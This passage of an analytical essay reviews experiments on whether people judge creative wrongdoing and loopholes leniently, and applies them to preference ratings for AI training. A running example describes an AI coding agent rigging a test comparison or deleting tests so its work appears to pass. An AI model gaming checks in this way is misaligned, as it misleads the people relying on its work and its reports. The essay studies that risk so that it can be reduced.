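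Two meta-analyses from November 2021 seem to contradict each other. *Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021) combined 36 studies with 6,783 participants and found a weak tendency for more creative people to be more unethical. The link appeared only in studies that measured unethical behavior with tests or other people's reports, not in those that asked people about their own misconduct (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022, *More creative people tend to also be more unethical*).

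Winchester and Medeiros (2021), in *In Bounds but Out of the Box*, combined 278 results from 23 articles and found that ethicality was positively correlated with creativity. The correlation was not significant when they analyzed ethical decision-making, leadership, culture and thought separately.

These findings can both be true because the two teams asked different questions. Storme and colleagues looked at whether creativity and unethical behavior go together. Winchester and Medeiros looked for effects of ethics on creativity, and many of the studies they included tested whether employees with ethical managers do more creative work. A company could have principled managers and inventive staff even if its most inventive employees were the most likely to pad their expenses. Winchester and Medeiros also included *Evil Genius?*, which was still in good standing at the time. Its reported result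 went against their conclusion, so removing it would probably strengthen their overall finding slightly.

It is less clear why Storme and colleagues found a link only with objective measures. People may hide their misconduct on questionnaires, so that only objective measures detect it. Alternatively, journals may have been more willing to publish small cheating experiments that found an effect, which would inflate the link in those studies. The advertising agency survey does not fit the pattern, since it relied on self-reports and still found a correlation.

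Creativity can be linked to both morality and harmful ideas in the same group of people. In *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* (2025), participants who scored higher on a morality scale also scored higher on creative personality (a correlation of 0.34). But those with more original ideas scored higher on malevolent creativity, meaning inventive ways to do harm (0.49). The study measured ideas rather than cheating, and people who think of more ideas have more chances to think of a harmful one.

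The evidence therefore supports at most a weak tendency for creative people to cheat more, and the largest experiment described here found no sign that creative thinking causes cheating. Even a strong tendency would not be direct evidence about raters, because nobody in the 2012 or 2023 experiments scored anyone else's cheating. People who are good at excusing their own lies might also be good at excusing other people's, but neither team tested that.

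## Experiments on how people judge creative wrongdoing

Psychologists have also tested whether people forgive creative cheating more readily than plain cheating. The main evidence is a set of six studies by Wiltermuth, Vincent and Gino (2017), in *Creativity in unethical behavior attenuates condemnation and breeds social contagion*. Participants judged a fictional culprit in three studies and something they had done themselves in two. In the remaining study, they worked alongside someone who cheated in front of them. Only that study included a comparison with someone who didn't cheat, so only it can test whether people prefer a creative cheat to a person who doesn't cheat. The other five can show at most that people treat creative cheating more leniently.

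Wiltermuth and colleagues expected people to judge creative wrongdoing more leniently because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores given to others. People admire creativity, so a creative theft might give them a better impression of the thief and lead them to judge the theft less harshly. A striking method might also distract them from the fact that it is wrong.

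The paper acknowledges a good argument for the opposite prediction. An ingenious culprit has gone to more trouble, which suggests a stronger wish to do wrong, and people judge intentional wrongs more harshly. *The road to heaven is paved with effort* (2016) supports this argument with experiments in which participants judged someone more harshly the more effort that person seemed to put into an immoral act, apparently because effort showed how much the goal mattered to them. In the tax example, raters who reasoned this way would mark down the rigged comparison more than the deleted tests, because rigging the comparison takes more work.

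Wiltermuth and colleagues predicted that the halo of cleverness would soften people's judgments only when the wrong did little harm. They argued that serious harm reveals so much about a culprit's character that cleverness can't make up for it. They expected the same when a culprit had thought carefully about the consequences and gone ahead anyway.

### The dishonest cashier

The first experiment used 247 master's students at an American law school, most of whom had practiced or taught law for at least two years. Each read about Pat, a cashier who steals $50 from a large shop after a customer pays in cash. In the plain version, Pat opens the register and takes the bill. In the creative version, Pat processes a fake return for the goods and then takes the bill.

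The students considered both thefts very unethical, but the fake return slightly less so (6.42 against 6.71 on a seven-point scale). The gap in recommended punishment was larger (5.01 against 5.65, or about half a standard deviation).

It isn't clear that creativity caused the difference. The students rated the fake return 3.27 out of 7 for creativity, which is higher than the 2.39 they gave the plain theft but still below the middle of the scale. Some students may have judged the plain theft more harshly because it could put Pat's colleagues under suspicion. Several cashiers share the register, and the theft leaves it $50 short, whereas the fake return makes the cash match the records.

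### Malware and the limits of leniency

The second experiment, with 419 people online, varied both creativity and harm. Participants read about Paul, who writes a program that emails people fake traffic tickets with a link that installs hidden software when opened. In the plain version, the program is "run-of-the-mill" and uses real street names and speed limits. In the creative version, it is "highly ingenious" and also uses location data to include each driver's actual speed. Both versions describe the program as taking a lot of effort, which helps separate creativity from effort.

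In the low-harm version, Paul sells the data to marketing firms and the software causes no computer problems. In the high-harm version, the software invades people's privacy and damages their computers. The researchers excluded 21 people who had apparently misread one of the scales, which left 398 in the results.

| Program | Harm | People | Average age | Unethical (0–100) | Punishment (1–9) | Would use it (1–9) |
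|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Low | 78 | 34.0 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Ingenious | Low | 163 | 34.5 | 75.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Plain | High | 88 | 34.1 | 86.1 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Ingenious | High | 69 | 38.9 | 89.3 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

When harm was low, people judged the ingenious program about 7 points less unethical than the plain one. When harm was high, they judged it 3 points more unethical, a difference that could easily be chance. Ingenuity made no clear difference to the recommended punishment at either level of harm. The last column shows how likely people said they would be to use the program if they had written it. Few said they would, but when harm was low, people said they were slightly more likely to use the ingenious program than the plain one.

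The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people see ingenuity as a sign of intent. Participants rated the ingenious program as slightly more deliberate than the plain one, and those who thought the act more deliberate tended to judge it more unethical. When harm was low, this link to intent was evidently not enough to cancel the leniency.

The stories again differ in more ways than the researchers intended. In the high-harm version, Paul acts "in order to cause problems and trouble for others", so his motive is also worse. The ingenious program also targets people through their driving speeds, and some participants may have felt less sorry for victims who had been speeding.

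*Dazzled by Creativity*, Gino's popular account of the research in Scientific American, opens with the forger and impostor Frank Abagnale, whose crimes it calls "dangerous and harmful". It claims that people judge such crimes less harshly because they are creative, but doesn't mention that the malware experiment found no leniency in its high-harm version.

### Uneven groups and a repeated number

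If each participant had an equal chance of joining any of the four groups, sizes this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred billion attempts. The 21 people left out are too few to explain the imbalance, and the paper doesn't explain it. The cause could be harmless, such as survey software that sent more people to one version by mistake. It would be more worrying if people had dropped out of some versions more than others, because the groups might then differ in ways that affect their answers.

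People who read about the ingenious, harmful program were on average more than four years older than those in any other group. Older participants generally judged the malware more harshly and were less willing to use it, so age could explain part of the apparent effect of harm. After a rough correction for age, based on the published correlations, the evidence that leniency depends on harm is about at the usual threshold for significance or just short of it. Age is less likely to explain the leniency in the low-harm version, because the two groups who read it were almost the same age.

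Oddly, the paper also gives the same F value, 4.974, for two different outcomes. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. One tests whether harm changed the effect of creativity on ethics ratings, and the other tests whether harm changed the effect of creativity on people's willingness to use the program. An exact repeat can indicate a copying error, but recalculating both values from the published averages gives about 5.0 each time, so it may well be a coincidence.

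The paper also contains some plain mistakes. For example, it reports that harm raised recommended punishment by 4.15 standard deviations, but its own averages imply a little under 0.5. Such mistakes don't change the main result, but they are a reason to want the raw data.

### Judging one version or both

The third experiment reused the malware story with a culprit called Paulina and an outcome close to that of the low-harm version. Some participants read that she released the program on a whim, and others read that she first thought carefully about the consequences. The paper reports that 268 people remained after exclusions and that 6 of them were then set aside because they misread a scale. That leaves 262, but the table of results covers only 245, and the paper doesn't account for the other 17.

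Participants judged the ingenious program less unethical than the plain one (68.57 against 78.33 out of 100). They also recommended a lighter punishment (6.67 against 7.27 on a nine-point scale) and thought better of Paulina's character. Contrary to the prediction, whether she had thought about the consequences made no clear difference. Leniency toward the ingenious program was somewhat greater when she had (about 11 points) than when she had not (about 8), but that could be chance.

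This time the researchers measured how harmful each participant thought the program was instead of varying the harm. Creativity reduced the recommended punishment only among people who saw little harm, but it lowered ethics ratings about equally however much harm people saw. In the previous experiment, harm had changed creativity's effect on the ethics ratings but not on the punishment. Together, the two experiments suggest that harm limits leniency, but their results differ on which kind of judgment it affects.

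The researchers then asked participants to imagine and judge the version they hadn't read. The gap shrank to about a third of its earlier size. The same people gave the ingenious program 71.00 and the plain one 74.51, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.081). Participants also denied that creativity makes wrongdoing less unethical, with an average answer of 2.22 on a scale where 1 meant "definitely not".

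People who reject a principle may try not to act on it once they can see that they are being tested on it. Raters who produce preference data usually see two answers side by side. If the same thing happens there, they would be less lenient when comparing two violations than when scoring each one separately. The experiment is only a rough guide, though, because participants had already judged one version before they imagined the other, and some may simply have wanted to be consistent.

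These figures give a rough estimate of the cleverness bonus, c, in the tax example. If ratings follow a bell curve and we draw one rating of each program at random, the separate ratings imply that the ingenious program would be rated less unethical about 62% of the time. That corresponds to a bonus of about 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry rule. When the same person judged both programs, the figure falls to about 56%, or a bonus of about 0.2.

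With the other numbers in the example unchanged, training would lower the rate of rule-bending from 2% to 1.4% with no bonus, leave it at 2% with a bonus of 0.2, and raise it to 3.8% with a bonus of 0.5. But participants rated how unethical an act was, while AI raters usually judge how good an answer is. Someone who thinks two tricks are equally wrong might still prefer the more interesting one, so the true bonus could be larger. If the violation seems harmful, the bonus could be zero or negative.

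### How people judge their own creative rule-breaking

In two further studies, people answered questions about their own past. In one, 132 people online described something bad they had done. Half were asked to describe a time when they "broke or bypassed rules", and half got the same request with "creatively" added. Those asked about creative rule-breaking rated their behavior as less unethical (4.51 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale).

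The two groups' ratings are hard to compare because the groups described different acts. The word "creatively" may have brought milder offenses to mind, such as a prank instead of a betrayal, as Wiltermuth and colleagues acknowledge. Independent coders judged that about 81% of the accounts in each group involved a moral rule. The groups were therefore about equally likely to describe moral offenses, but those offenses may still have differed in seriousness. The coders also rated how creative each act was, and their ratings did not predict how unethical the participants thought it was.

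The other study asked all participants for a time when they had creatively broken a moral rule, and 290 gave a usable answer. Those who considered their act more creative judged it very slightly less unethical. The correlation was −0.08, which was not statistically significant before controlling for gender and just reached significance afterward.

Leniency seemed confined to people who had acted without much thought. The researchers had predicted this, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Paulina's story had shown no such pattern. Harm made no difference here, perhaps because people play down harm they themselves have caused.

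We can learn little about raters from either study, because raters have no comparable reason to excuse the outputs they judge. But the studies suggest a problem for anyone who rates work they helped produce, such as a programmer reviewing code they wrote with an AI assistant.

### Cheating in front of others

In the last experiment, people watched real cheating. 216 business students took part in groups of three, each joined by a confederate of the researchers who posed as a fourth student. Members took turns as quizmaster. The quizmaster spent five minutes teaching the others from an information sheet, then read out multiple-choice questions for them to answer on paper. Correct answers earned bonuses for both the quizmaster and the people answering.

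The confederate always went first. In some groups, the confederate suggested that the quizmaster cheat in a plain way, by smiling after reading the correct option, and then did so. In others, the confederate suggested a creative method, which was to hold the question card by a different corner for each answer, such as the upper left for A and the lower left for B. In the remaining groups, the confederate didn't suggest cheating.

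When their own turns came, 62.5% of students in the card groups cheated, compared with 40.3% in the smile groups and 1.4% in the groups where nobody had suggested it. Members of the same group tended to behave alike, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of 24 groups per method than of 72 individuals. The difference between the two methods was still significant when analyzed that way (p = 0.017). Students in the card groups also reported less guilt than those in the smile groups, although more of them had cheated.

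Afterwards, the students rated the confederate on several qualities, using seven-point scales. For ethics, the card cheat scored 5.57, the smiling cheat 4.38 and the confederate who didn't cheat 6.06. The gap between the two cheats is more than a standard deviation and is by far the largest sign of leniency towards creative cheating in the paper. But the students still considered the card cheat significantly less ethical than the confederate who didn't cheat.

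The students rated the card cheat as cleverer than the honest confederate (5.44 against 4.68), so a student who cared enough about cleverness could still have preferred the cheat overall. The paper reports no overall rating. People who rate AI outputs often give one, so the experiment can't rule out that they would prefer clever cheating outright.

There is also reason to doubt that creativity explains the gap between the two cheats. A separate group of 101 people rated the card method 4.76 out of 7 for creativity and the smile 4.36, a difference of only 0.4 points. It would be surprising if such a small difference led to a gap of 1.2 points in ethics ratings. The card signal may have worked better, since a smile is easier to miss or misread than the position of a card. The students earned more money when they got the answers right, so they may have been kinder to the confederate who gave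 them the more useful signal.

How the researchers counted cheating could also have affected the copying rates. The confederate, who knew which method the group had learned, recorded whether each student used it and left out unclear cases. A smile is more often ambiguous than a change in how someone holds a card, so leaving out unclear cases probably missed more of the plain cheating. Finally, students' ratings of the confederate's ethics did not explain who copied the cheating, though Wiltermuth and colleagues had expected people to copy creative methods because those methods seemed less wrong.

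### What remains without Gino's data

In statements on the Many Co-Authors site, Wiltermuth and Vincent say Gino ran the cashier experiment and collected the responses for the study that compared creative with ordinary rule-breaking in people's pasts. Wiltermuth collected the data for both malware experiments and the other study of past behavior, and Vincent collected the data for the quiz. Wiltermuth says he never had the raw data from the cashier experiment and can't reproduce the results of either study that used Gino's data.

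The 2017 paper is not one of the four that Data Colada challenged in 2023, but nobody can now check those two studies, so it is safer to set them aside. That removes the experiment on law students, who were the most like professional judges of wrongdoing because of their training. It also removes the larger of the paper's two reductions in punishment. The smaller reduction comes from the Paulina experiment, and there was no reduction in the experiment with Paul.

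The best remaining evidence that uninvolved observers are lenient therefore comes from a single story about malware, told in two slightly different versions. Both versions suggest leniency when harm is low, and the result is fairly strong for the second (p < 0.001 for ethics ratings). But something peculiar to that story, such as the speeding victims, could have caused the leniency both times. The quiz tested a different kind of cheating, but its judges had a financial interest in it.

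Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of any of the six studies. A good replication would use many violations, with clever and plain versions that other people had already matched for harm, motive and the chance of getting caught. It would also include honest work that achieved less, so that raters could prefer the cheating.

None of the six studies directly tests the halo explanation either. The paper's analyses suggest that people recommended lighter punishments because they considered the creative acts less unethical, but do not show that admiration for the culprit led to that judgment.

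### Does competence soften moral judgment?

A clever violation also displays competence, so research on how people form impressions of each other offers some independent evidence. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin asked 99 students for their overall impressions of imaginary people described by two adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "skillful". Competence improved impressions of immoral people by 1.2 standard deviations, less than the 1.9 for moral people.

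On average, competent but immoral people still made a negative impression, while incompetent but moral people made a positive one. This is evidence against an outright preference for competent wrongdoers, at least when people judge someone's character as a whole.

Landy and colleagues had 640 people online read short stories about someone pursuing a good or a bad goal. Competence improved impressions of characters with good goals by 1.63 standard deviations, but of those with bad goals by only 0.14. The researchers' explanation is that competence makes people more likely to achieve their aims, which is welcome only if the aims are good. When they asked 113 students directly which traits they would prefer an immoral person to have, the students preferred incompetence.

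Seriousness also mattered, as in the malware experiment. Another 225 people read about a man called Mike who was moral, slightly immoral or very immoral. People expected that learning he was competent would slightly improve their impression of him if he was slightly immoral. If he was very immoral, they expected it to worsen their impression, though that result just missed statistical significance.

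Raters may divide in a similar way over the rigged comparison in the tax example. Some might see it as a harmless shortcut past annoying tests and credit the agent's skill, while others might think about the customers paying the wrong tax and find the same skill alarming, because an agent that can hide one fault so well could hide others.

These experiments mostly concern a person's general abilities, not skill shown in the wrongdoing itself. Landy and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Bogdan Wojciszke and others that came closer to testing such skill. People who pursued immoral goals made an especially bad impression when they did so competently. But the competent wrongdoers also succeeded where the incompetent ones failed, so participants may have been reacting to the greater harm. In the malware experiments, by contrast, both the plain and the ingenious program worked.

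Other attractive qualities can help or hurt a wrongdoer too. *Humanizing the Transgressor and Lightening the Immoral Behavior* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people judge the moral character of those they like more leniently, as the halo account would predict. But people may not be more lenient when the quality helped the culprit commit the offense. Dolan (2025), in *Unattractive faces may get a break*, reports a study in which people judging cases such as a blind-date swindle were more lenient towards defendants with unattractive faces. Ingenuity always helps the culprit commit a clever violation, so it could count against them as good looks apparently did in the swindle.

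The evidence from real workplaces is more about useful results than ingenuity. *I don't want to be near you, unless…* tested in three field studies whether colleagues shun employees who behave unethically. Unethical behavior led to less conflict and exclusion when the employee performed well. Eckert (2016), in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good*, reports that the studies surveyed 1,040 people, including more than 300 supervisor-employee pairs, and that the pattern held regardless of the organization's ethical culture.

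The researchers suggest that colleagues may overlook a good performer's misconduct because the organization benefits from the work. They didn't test whether the misconduct was clever, and their surveys can't rule out that other differences between high and low performers could explain the result. The likely parallel in AI training is a rater who wants the tests to pass and doesn't care how.

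## Experiments on how people judge loopholes

The cashier, the malware writer and the card cheat all broke a rule outright. Someone who uses a loophole can claim to have followed the rule, and people might be lenient for that reason even if they don't admire the trick. Psychologists at MIT and Harvard have studied how much trouble people expect a loophole to cause. Other researchers, mostly interested in law, have studied whether people think using a loophole breaks the rule and whether they blame the person who used it.

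### Children who technically obey

In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) first surveyed 260 American parents about their 425 children. According to the parents, 60% of the children used loopholes or had in the past, usually starting at age five or six. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Some parents said such tricks made them laugh, which they attributed to the "added brainpower".

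The researchers then wrote nine stories based on the parents' examples, each with three possible endings. After a parent says "Put down the tablet", for instance, the child might obey, openly defy the parent, or put the tablet down and keep looking at it. Fifty-five adults each read three stories with each kind of ending. They rated from 0 to 3 how much trouble the child would get into, how upset the parent would be and how funny the parent would find it.

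The adults expected a loophole to cause 0.65 points less trouble than defiance and to leave the parent 0.68 points less upset. They also expected the parent to find it funnier than either defiance (by 0.77 points) or obedience (by 0.65). The stakes also mattered. In one story, a parent tells a child not to go outside alone, and the child goes out with the dog. Adults expected this loophole to cause more trouble than openly eating all the popcorn after a parent had said not to.

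Children seem to make similar predictions. In a pilot with 20 children aged 4 to 10, eight smiled or laughed at the loophole, while one did so at the obedient ending and one at the defiant ending. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) had 78 children rate how much trouble each behavior would lead to on a four-point scale. The children rated loopholes 0.39 points below defiance and 1.82 points above obedience. *Learning Loopholes* (2025), which covers four studies with 733 participants, confirms that children expect less trouble for loopholes than for defiance and finds that they get better at inventing loopholes between ages 5 and 10.

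### When the loophole is immoral

Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, used stories about adults to test whether loopholes still have an advantage when the behavior is immoral. Half of the 360 participants read 12 neutral stories, such as one in which a housemate tells Omar not to bounce balls in the kitchen. Omar either takes his basketball outside, keeps bouncing it there, or bounces it in the living room. The other participants read 12 stories about moral wrongs. In one, Finn takes a package from a neighbor's porch and a friend tells him to put it back. Finn either returns it, keeps it, or returns it and steals a different one.

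Participants saw one ending per story and rated it from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher or lower loopholes scored than the other two responses.

| Rating of loopholes | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, compared with obedience | +4.30 | +5.06 |
| Trouble, compared with defiance | −1.14 | −0.25 (not significant) |
| Upset, compared with obedience | +4.76 | +5.03 |
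| Upset, compared with defiance | −1.28 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Funny, compared with obedience | +1.11 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Funny, compared with defiance | +1.13 | +0.15 (not significant) |

In the neutral stories, defiance brought roughly 5.4 points more trouble than obedience, and using a loophole avoided only about a fifth of that extra trouble. The children's ratings imply a similar fraction. People therefore expect a loophole to cause slightly less trouble than defiance and far more than obedience. This is consistent with people treating loopholes leniently, but only the humor ratings show any sign of an outright preference for them. Participants gave no overall rating, so we don't know how much the extra amusement would offset the extra trouble.

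The comparison with obedience also leaves out the case that matters most for AI training, in which someone tries, fails and admits it. In these stories, the obedient person always gives the other person what they asked for, like the agent that fixes the tax program. We therefore can't infer from the results whether people would prefer the rigged comparison to an honest report that three tests still fail.

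In the moral stories, the advantage of loopholes over defiance was too small to distinguish from zero, and so was the difference in humor. People may still judge the two differently, because the margin of error for trouble runs from slightly worse than defiance to about 0.6 points better. But the advantage was clearly smaller than in the neutral stories (p = 0.002). Harm seemed to limit leniency towards creative crimes in a similar way.

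### Choosing between a loophole and defiance

In a second experiment, Parece and colleagues showed 150 other people both the loophole and the defiant ending of each story and asked which would cause more trouble. They wondered whether people would now consider an immoral loophole worse than defiance, since using a loophole treats a serious matter as a game.

The published regression implies that people picked defiance over the loophole as the worse response about 85% of the time in the neutral stories and 68% of the time in the moral ones. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the loophole would therefore score 1.7 points higher than defiance in the neutral stories and 0.75 points higher in the moral ones. A developer who collected such choices as preference data would usually record the loophole as the better response, even in the moral stories.

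The moral result is less secure than it looks because the analysis apparently treated all 1,800 choices as independent. Each person made 12 of them, and everyone in a group read the same 12 stories, so the estimates seem more precise than they are. This hardly matters for the neutral stories, where the preference is large, but a few unusual stories could have strongly affected the 68%.

In the malware experiment, leniency shrank to about a third when people judged both versions. Here it persisted when people compared the versions directly, and in the moral stories it became easier to detect. One possible reason is that a forced choice picks up differences too small to show on a ten-point scale. Another is that people were predicting someone else's anger. A person who believes that a trick doesn't excuse wrongdoing can still expect it to make a friend less angry.

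### Possible reasons for the leniency

Participants didn't rate how clever the loopholes were, so something other than cleverness may explain the leniency. The most obvious alternative is that many loopholes partly satisfy the request. When Omar moves to the living room, the kitchen is at least quiet. Finn's loophole doesn't even partly satisfy the request, because a neighbor still loses a package. Parece and colleagues suggest that differences in harm may explain why moral loopholes get no leniency, but they didn't test this. Because the loophole and the defiance had different results, the stories can't separate leniency toward loopholes from a response to those results.

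Raters may also have been unsure whether the person bent the rule on purpose. Nothing in the 2021 stories showed whether the child had understood the parent. In one, a parent tells a boy to stop playing on his Xbox and he picks up a PlayStation. A nine-year-old thought the boy might get into no trouble "because he might have been confused". Parece and colleagues doubt that this explains adults' ratings, since nobody could plausibly have misunderstood the requests in their stories. People may give an AI system more benefit of the doubt, because language models sometimes misread instructions.

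Kara-Yakoubian's *breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which 1,053 people read about morally relevant acts in fictitious countries. Participants thought less of someone when the act was illegal than when the same act was legal. People who stay within the letter of a rule may therefore avoid some of the blame. The effect may be weaker for instructions from a housemate or a user, which are not laws.

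Finally, people may judge a loophole less harshly because it amuses them, which would be the closest thing in these experiments to a reward for cleverness. Humor and leniency both disappeared in the moral stories, which is consistent with humor causing the leniency. But a serious wrong such as theft could make people less amused and, separately, less lenient. A better test would compare witty and dull loopholes that have the same result.

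### Predicting a reaction is different from giving a rating

The main limitation of these experiments is that participants mostly predicted how upset someone else, such as a mother or housemate, would be, rather than reporting their own reactions. The main exception is the smiles and laughter in the pilot with 20 children. No participants, including these children, graded a piece of work.

Predictions can differ from ratings in either direction. Films and family anecdotes may lead participants to believe that parents find tricks funny, even if real parents are tired of them. Participants may also enjoy a loophole more than the person whose instruction it defeats. In AI training, a user who presses thumbs-down is in the housemate's position, because the AI system has bent the user's own request. A contractor who rates other people's conversations is a bystander and loses nothing if the trick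 works. Participants who read the stories predicted the reactions of people in the user's position, but did not give their own reactions as bystanders.

"Trouble" is also a social consequence, which can depend on who has power over whom. In half of the stories that Parece and colleagues used, the instruction came from someone with more power, such as a boss, and in the other half it came from an equal. An AI system's answer doesn't get anyone into trouble in that sense. A rater who thinks a loophole deserves a milder telling-off might still give it the lowest score for quality.

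### The letter of a rule and its purpose

Experiments on law come closer to asking people for their own verdict. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, compared breaking a law's wording with violating its perceived intention. In their first study, 81 people imagined driving on a road with a 55 mph limit. Nobody who imagined driving at 57 mph thought they should get a ticket, although 75% said it was illegal. At 87 mph, 88% thought they should get one. In another study, people imagined parking across a painted line. About 97% thought they deserved a ticket if the car blocked another space, but only 52% did if it stuck out towards a wall.

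Those drivers all broke the letter of the law, so the results show that people forgive harmless technical breaches. A study of disabled parking tested a case closer to a loophole. The rule allowed anyone whose car had a disabled license plate to use a disabled space. Half of the 60 participants imagined that they weren't disabled but were driving a car with the plate, so parking in the space would follow the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose. The others imagined that they were disabled but had borrowed a friend's car without the plate, so parking there would break only the letter.

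| Judgment | Kept the letter, defeated the purpose | Broke only the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The parking was illegal | 23% | 83% |
| It violated the law's intention | 80% | 37% |
| The driver should get a ticket | 33% | 57% |

Garcia and colleagues emphasize that a third of the people in the loophole group thought they deserved a ticket although they had broken no written rule. This shows that defeating a rule's purpose can bring blame by itself. But two-thirds would have let the loophole go unpunished, and people were more willing to ticket the disabled driver, whom the rule existed to help (last row). With 30 people in each group, that difference just missed the usual significance cutoff (p = 0.06, one-tailed). People may have answered as they thought a traffic officer should, since officers can only enforce the written rule. They were also judging themselves, which may have made them more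 forgiving.

The experiment can't measure leniency either. It didn't include a plain violation, in which a driver has neither a disability nor a plate, so we can't tell how much the plate reduced the blame.

A much larger project asked whether people think a rule has been broken when its wording and purpose conflict. Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) gives an example from the survey. To prevent accidents, a law punishes any driver whose breath contains a trace of alcohol. One driver has used mouthwash containing alcohol, which violates the law's wording but endangers no one. Another has taken ecstasy, which goes against the law's purpose but doesn't show up on the breath test.

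A rule's wording and purpose both influenced people's answers, but wording generally mattered more. According to Parece and colleagues' summary, people tended to say that acts like the ecstasy driver's did not break the law but were morally blameworthy, and that acts like the mouthwash driver's broke the law but were not morally blameworthy. The balance between wording and purpose varied between countries, and legal experts relied on wording more than other people did.

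Hannikainen also found that people followed a rule's wording more closely in a game that rewarded two players for giving the same answer without communicating. The wording gives both players something obvious to agree on, even if they disagree about what is right. Developers who reward raters for agreeing with each other could create the same incentive, and raters might then accept more loopholes.

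### "Was the rule broken?" and "Was this wrong?"

These findings suggest that whether raters accept a loophole could depend on the question they are asked. In the tax example, the rigged comparison leaves the tests unmodified, so a rater may well answer no to "Was the rule broken?" but may answer yes to "Was this wrong?", because customers still pay the wrong tax. Deleting the tests is both against the rule and wrong, so the first question leads raters to judge the two violations differently even if they see nothing clever in the rigging.

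Suppose the formula for the tax example includes no cleverness bonus, and raters who notice the rigged comparison take off nothing because they decide the agent kept the rule. The rigged report then beats the honest one 62% of the time instead of 49%, and at b = 0.1 training would raise the rate of rule-bending from 2% to about 75%. The numbers are again illustrative, but they show that literal-minded raters could do as much damage as raters who admire tricks.

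In practice, people don't fully separate the two questions. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,473 participants for *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*. In the first, 127 law students in Ireland read about rules with either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a nuclear power plant allows only trained staff into its control room, either to keep the plant safe or to hide inhumane research on radiation. The students judged people who violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither.

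Defeating a rule's good purpose raised agreement that the person had broken the rule by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.35 points for a bad purpose, which was not significant. Students who thought someone had done "a bad thing" were more likely to say that the person had broken the rule (a correlation of 0.60). Their view of the act evidently influenced how they read the rule, although the rule's wording had the largest effect.

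A rater's opinion of an instruction could therefore affect whether they see a violation. Someone who considers the shop's ban on editing tests a sensible safeguard might be more likely to say that the rigged comparison breaks it than someone who thinks the tests are pointless bureaucracy.

How long people think also matters. Flanagan and colleagues found that time pressure pushed verdicts away from the literal wording, while a forced delay brought them closer to it. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida found the same pattern in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* when they compared spontaneous with more analytic judgments. Hurried raters may still not be stricter with loopholes, because participants in these studies read a description of exactly what the person had done. A rater in a hurry may never discover that the comparison is rigged, and one with more time may discover it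 and then decide that it technically follows the instruction. More time could therefore raise the chance of noticing, d, while lowering the penalty, p, so the overall effect could go either way.

### Language models' ratings of the same stories

AI models often replace human raters, so researchers have also given them loophole stories. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) compared eight language models with 180 adults on 36 stories. In each story, the person giving the instruction had power over the person receiving it. The newest model was GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

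At least six of the eight models predicted that loopholes would cause significantly less trouble than defiance, as people did. Fewer matched people's ratings of how upset the other person would be, and several greatly overestimated the trouble even for someone who simply obeyed. People found loopholes slightly funnier than the other responses. Three models also rated loopholes funnier on average, but no model showed a significant difference. Each model answered each question about a story only twice, with the answer options in a different order, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

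Murthy and colleagues also asked language models to come up with new loopholes. GPT-3.5 produced a valid one 60% of the time, compared with 77% for people. Most of the other models often gave irrelevant or incoherent answers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the failure to recognize humor is weak evidence about current models. But the trouble ratings show that a model can reproduce people's milder predictions for loopholes without any measurable sign that it recognizes the joke. An AI judge might therefore learn leniency towards loopholes from human writing even if nothing like amusement affects its scores. However, the models, like the human participants, predicted how a character in a story would react. Asking a model to grade the loophole itself could give a different result.

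## Leniency among people who rate others' work

The participants who judged a fictional thief or predicted a housemate's annoyance mostly had nothing at stake. Managers, customers and inspectors often do, because a rating can lose them a colleague's goodwill or save them money. Research on their ratings suggests several reasons for leniency that don't involve cleverness, some of which could be mistaken for admiration in preference data.

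### Generous raters, harsh raters and the halo effect

The opposite of rater leniency is severity, in which a rater scores everyone's work too low. Both affect the general level of a rater's scores. The halo effect instead makes the scores for one person's different qualities too similar.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He examined the scores army officers gave their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and found the correlations between them "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique correlated 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. A man's build should reveal little about his character, so Thorndike concluded that officers formed a general impression of each man and let it affect every score.

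Correlations like these can't show how much of the similarity is due to the halo effect, because good qualities sometimes go together. Raters who give a program high marks for both elegance and correctness may be right, if elegant programs tend to have fewer bugs. To measure the halo effect, researchers need an independent check on one of the qualities. For example, they could run hidden tests on the programs and see whether raters give elegant ones higher marks for correctness than plain ones that pass the same tests.

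Personality explains a little of why some raters are more generous than others. Lab Manager's *Supervisors' Personality Traits Can Have an Outsized Influence on Job Performance Appraisal* (2014) reports on a meta-analysis of 21 studies, led by Michael Harari of Florida Atlantic University, which found that agreeable supervisors give higher ratings. The correlation was 0.25, so agreeableness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in leniency. Other traits were more weakly linked to leniency, and studies have found mixed results on whether conscientious people rate more harshly.

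A generous rater could give high marks to all honest work and still fail all work that breaks the rules. But differences in generosity can distort an experiment in which each person scores only one kind of output. If more generous people happened to score the rigged comparisons in the tax example, and stricter people scored the deleted tests, raters would seem to have rewarded the rigged comparisons for cleverness.

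### Ratings that affect someone's pay

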